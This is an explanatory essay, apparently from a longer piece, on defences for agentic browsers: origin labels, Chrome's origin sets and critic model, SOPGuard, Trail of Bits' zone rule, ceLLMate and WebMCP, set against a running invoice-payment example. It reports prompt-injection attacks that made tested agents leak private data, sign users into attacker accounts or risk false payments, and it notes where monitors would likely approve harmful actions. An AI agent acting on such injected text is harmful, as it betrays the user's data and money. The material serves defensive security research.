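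*SPIDES* (2026) describes a system for browser agents in which labels state whether content is trusted and list the parties that may read it. For example, a site could mark a saved card number as readable only by the user and that site. The user chooses which sites may label their own content, and the software ignores labels from all others.

Even this label would not cover the chat app, because only the user and web origins can be permitted readers. If the agent typed the card number into the supplier's form in a WebView, the label would correctly allow the supplier to receive it, but the chat app could read it too.

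## Can rules about origins contain an agent that misjudges a layer?

Labels will sometimes be wrong, and an agent may then believe the customer's comment or obey the advertisement. Another kind of defence tries to limit the damage by controlling which sites an agent may read, which it may act on, and what it may carry between them.

Browsers already apply such a rule to scripts through the same-origin policy, but an agent can defeat the policy's purpose without violating it. Suppose the agent reads the invoice and then opens the user's bank website, where the user is already signed in. The invoice's text is still in the agent's history, the record of the task that the model receives at every step, so the agent can type it into the bank's payment form. It could also type the user's bank balance into a form on the supplier's page. The browser wouldn't block either action, because no script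 has read another origin's content.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same-origin policy has always let people copy text from one site to another, because they know about the transfer and have chosen it. An agent can copy text just as freely, but the user may not know.

### How seven browsers handled frames and tabs

An agentic browser has an agent built in or added as an extension. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven of them on a Mac in January and February 2026. They made harmless pages that gave different facts about a fictional woman called Alice, then asked each agent about her. If an answer included a fact that appeared only in a frame, the agent had read the frame.

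| Browser and agent | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed into a page when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to switch to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With the user's permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With the user's permission | Yes |
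| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With the user's permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Atlas, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could each read a frame from another origin and type into a page. If an attacker used hostile text to take control of one of these agents, the agent could pass one site's content to another. The same-origin policy would therefore protect the user only as well as the agent resisted prompt injection.

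Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas with their own test pages. In Agent Mode, the agent took content from a frame and submitted it to the surrounding page, which had a different origin. The frame could also obtain content from the surrounding page. This second case is more worrying for the invoice, because many pages contain advertising frames, while private pages seldom appear in frames on other people's sites.

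The tests produced no working injection for Chrome, Claude for Chrome or Comet, though developing a sophisticated one was not a goal. For those three, the tests show only that a barrier was missing.

An agent's memory can also mix origins without any injection. Towards the end of the tests, Comet could still list animals that Alice liked, using pages it had visited much earlier. The researchers warn that an agent might recognise a fake bank page but later give the user the page's phone number because it has forgotten where the number came from.

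Brave, Google and Microsoft sent the researchers thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out. The researchers recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

In July, after the demonstration on Atlas, OpenAI announced that it was closing the browser and moving some of its agentic features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). The demonstration doesn't show how OpenAI's current products behave. The move to an extension isn't reassuring in itself, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner were most worried about Claude for Chrome, which, as an extension, could run its own scripts in any page or frame.

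Vendors have also responded unevenly to other reports. In June, the security company LayerX described a way for a malicious page to make six AI browsing products reveal login details. LayerX said that OpenAI had fixed the flaw in Atlas, that Perplexity had closed the report without acting, and that Anthropic's attempted fix had not worked, as 文少 (2026) reported on a Chinese technology news site.

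### Chrome's lists of permitted origins

Google announced a more direct answer in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Agent Origin Sets, two lists that Chrome keeps for each task:

- Gemini may read content from **read-only origins**.
- On **read-writable origins**, it may also click and type.

The planning model can propose a new origin but can't add it, because a separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. This function never receives web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. The user can also share a page with the agent.

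If a frame's origin is on neither list, Chrome doesn't send the frame's content to the model. The agent therefore wouldn't see the advertisement on the invoice if the gating function classified the advertisement as irrelevant. Data from the permitted origins can go only to the read-writable ones. Chrome also stops the model from opening web addresses it has made up, because such an address could carry private data to whoever receives the request.

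Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's goal before Chrome performs it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planner has to try something else, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

Keeping the critic away from the page protects it from hostile text but also leaves it with little evidence. If the agent acted on the customer's comment and entered a false account number, the critic would receive a description of an agent filling in a payment form to pay an invoice. The critic would probably approve, since that is what the user requested. The origin sets wouldn't help either, because the comment comes from the supplier's permitted origin.

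The user would then be the last safeguard. Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before a purchase or payment.

The first version of the origin sets was simpler than the design and tracked only the read-writable list. This may explain why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few weeks later. But a gating function might also have classified the frames as relevant to a question about the whole page.

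It is unclear how much of the full design Chrome now enforces. In August 2026, Berschadski (2026) described the critic and the limits on origins as two of the three pillars of Chrome's protection for agents in *Future Mode Part 2*, but didn't say whether the read-only list was in use. In Chromium's source code from June, checks for navigation between origins were on by default, including a prompt before sensitive sites, but the setting that confirms each move to a new origin was off. The code also included an option to hide frames from other sites in screenshots, but only as part of a screenshot method that was off by default. Google can change such settings for particular users, so the code doesn't prove what any given copy of Chrome does.

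### Tracking where each piece of text came from

Chrome decides which sites may take part in a task. Wang and colleagues instead follow the text as the agent moves it around. Their system, SOPGuard, works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with the page's origin.
2. When the model writes something new, such as a summary, the software asks the model which stored items it used. The new text inherits their origins.
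3. Before the agent types into a page, the software compares the text's origins with the page's origin.
4. If any of them differ, the software stops the agent and asks the user to approve or refuse the transfer.

If $O_x$ is the set of origins behind a piece of text $x$, and $o(w)$ is the origin of the page $w$ that would receive it, the agent may type without asking only if:

$$O_x \subseteq \{o(w)\}$$

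This has the same form as the rule for accepting a value from a list of parties, but only web origins can be on the list.

To measure the problem, the researchers built SOPBench, which consists mainly of imitation websites. The agent first handled private information on one site, such as an airline or a pharmacy. It then visited another, such as a discussion forum, where hostile text was meant to make it reveal that information. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact information the attacker wanted.

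Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had declined the earlier report because it lacked a complete injection, but these results show that complete injections were not hard to find.

The agents could also leak information without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame on another site and had the open-source browser BrowserOS summarise the whole outer page, frame included, in a text box on that site. The summary contained private information from the frame every time, with each of three models. BrowserOS leaked nothing when it visited ordinary pages one after another, with no hostile text.

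Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS cut the leak rate to zero in the main tests. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the agent's success rate did not change significantly. Extra model calls also add to the running cost. Prompt injection detectors did much worse on the same kinds of pages. One, WebSentinel, missed almost no hostile pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Another, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages.

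Wang and colleagues report zero violations, but they don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it. A user who approved every request without reading it would still lose data.

The second step is also a weak point, because it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to deceive. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human labels, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. Attacks aimed at this step raised the leak rate slightly, and they needed many more attempts than an ordinary attack.

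In the invoice example, SOPGuard would protect the user's secrets better than the payment. If the agent copied an account number from the supplier's page to the bank's, SOPGuard would ask the user to approve sending data between those two origins. The user expects this, and the request would name the supplier even if the number came from the customer's comment. If the payment form were on the supplier's own site, the two origins would match and SOPGuard wouldn't ask.

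### A stricter rule that needs no model

The security company Trail of Bits proposed a simpler approach in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides an agentic browser into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state;
- third-party servers, where the model usually runs;
- browsing origins, meaning the websites that hold the user's data, each of which is a zone of its own;
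- the external network, which includes everything an attacker controls.

Harm comes from information moving between these zones in particular ways. Private data from a website and untrusted text can enter the chat. Information in the chat can change what happens on a site, for example by signing the user in, or it can leave in a request to an outside server.

Each movement may be tolerable alone, but an agent that reads a stranger's text and a private page, and can also send requests, has everything an attacker needs to steal data. Trail of Bits demonstrated such thefts on several agentic browsers, which it did not name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. In another demonstration, an agent silently signed the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might have entered private information.

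The company's proposed rule counts the origins that have entered the chat. If there are none, the agent may send requests anywhere. If there is one, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If there are two or more, it may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

Unlike SOPGuard, this rule doesn't rely on the model to identify where its text came from. But it would prevent a lot of useful work. An agent that read the invoice and then opened the bank's site would have two origins in its chat and could not make the payment. Wang and colleagues tested a similar assumption, that everything the agent writes depends on every page it has read. They found that it gave inaccurate labels and would lead to many false alarms. The strict rule makes more sense for an agent that only summarises pages.

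### Checking requests instead of clicks

Rules about clicks are hard to write because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen at that moment. Blocking one route to a website may also leave others open. When researchers stopped an agent from going directly to a website, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. However an agent navigates the screen, it can place an order only if a request reaches the shop's server. In this design, the website publishes an "agent sitemap" that explains what each kind of request does. The site's developers or another trusted party writes rules for these actions, such as a maximum price, and a model selects the rules that fit the user's task.

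The prototype, a Chrome extension, blocked the prompt injection attacks in a benchmark called WASP and increased the time taken by 7.25% to 15%. The models chose and filled in the right rules with an accuracy above 94%, but a wrong choice could leave the agent with more freedom than the task requires.

This approach suits an agent that misjudges a layer because the extension can block a request that breaks the rules, whatever caused the agent's mistake. Suppose the rules allowed one payment of up to 200 euros. If the comment led the agent to send a second payment, or 2,000 euros, the extension would block the request. A false account number would still get through unless the rules also specified the correct account, because ceLLMate doesn't track whether untrusted text influenced a request.

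Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the method needs correct rules and burdens web developers. A large shop might publish a sitemap, but a small supplier probably won't.

All these rules also assume that a web page can't give the agent orders in the user's name. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions, assuming an attacker had already taken over the process that displays a page. In all nine, the attacker could send the agent forged instructions or read stored data such as past conversations. The software did not properly check whether messages to the agent came from the user.

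### Functions instead of a screen

An agent would have fewer chances to misread a screen if it could call a website's functions instead. WebMCP is a proposed way for websites to offer agents these functions, each with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. The supplier could declare one function that returns the amount due and another that pays it, so the agent wouldn't have to find a button or guess what it does.

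Google opened a public trial in Chrome 149 in June 2026. The technology is still experimental. The Web Machine Learning Community Group publishes the draft specification and states that it is not a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

WebMCP could give an agent information that the same-origin policy does not. A site can attach a hint to any function that returns material from outsiders. If the supplier used one function for the invoice total and another, marked as untrusted, for customer comments, the agent could tell them apart even though they share an origin. Other hints identify functions that only read information and those with serious consequences, such as transferring money. According to Google's guidance for websites, frames and sites from other origins can't see or use a site's functions by default, though the site can share them with origins it names. This is much safer than the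 old Android bridge, which every frame on a page could use.

The hints are only as reliable as the site that writes them. On 9 June 2026, Google warned developers of agents that a malicious site could hide instructions in a function's name, description or parameters. An honest site's function could also return hostile text posted by a user. Google advises developers to limit the agent to relevant origins, ask the user before important actions, and assume a function changes something unless the site clearly states otherwise.

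That advice is sensible, but an agent that follows it still faces the same problems it has with the screen. A function that returns the invoice total could still return a false number. A malicious site could also describe a payment function as one that only reads information, and an agent that trusted the description would see no need to ask the user.

### What the rules can enforce in a WebView

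The systems above run inside a browser or alongside one. In the invoice example, the chat app displays the page in a WebView, and the agent operates the phone from outside. None of these researchers tested that arrangement.

Chromium's source code from August 2026 has the agent's checks in Chrome's own browser code, which organises them by user profile and tab. A WebView belongs to the app that displays it and is not a Chrome tab. This implies that Chrome's origin sets would not apply to the invoice, though Google does not say so. The other systems would lack information they need.

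| Rule | What the software needs to know | What is probably missing for a WebView |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | The origin of every page and frame that the agent visits | Chrome's agent code plays no part |
| SOPGuard | The origin of each page that the agent reads or types into | The phone agent has no reliable address for the page |
| Trail of Bits' rule | Every origin that has entered the chat | The agent may not know that a frame or a new page has appeared |
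| ceLLMate | The contents of each web request | The chat app sends the requests, usually encrypted |

WebMCP might not solve this either. The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* reports that calling a function requires an open browser tab or webview. But even if the chat app's WebView supported WebMCP, the app could probably inject a script that declares a false payment function on the supplier's page. The function would appear under the supplier's origin.

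A Custom Tab gives a phone agent a more reliable address, but Chrome's agent rules probably don't apply to that agent. Those rules govern Chrome's own agent, whereas a phone agent's taps reach the tab from outside, much as a person's would. To get the protection of the origin sets, the user would probably have to give the task to Chrome's agent.

Software on the phone could still enforce a cruder version of SOPGuard by treating each app as a single origin. If the agent took an account number from the chat app and tried to enter it in the bank's app, the software would detect data moving between apps and ask the user. But it would not detect the agent copying a private message into the supplier's page, because both are inside the chat app.

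A safer version would treat every page in a WebView as having an unknown origin that matches nothing, including other pages in the same app. The accessibility tree gives each element's type, which may be enough for the software to recognise a WebView. The agent would then need approval whenever it typed information from elsewhere into such a page or used information from the page elsewhere. That would be tiresome for everyday browsing but reasonable for a payment. However, the approval request could truthfully identify the source or destination only as a page inside the chat app, not as the supplier.
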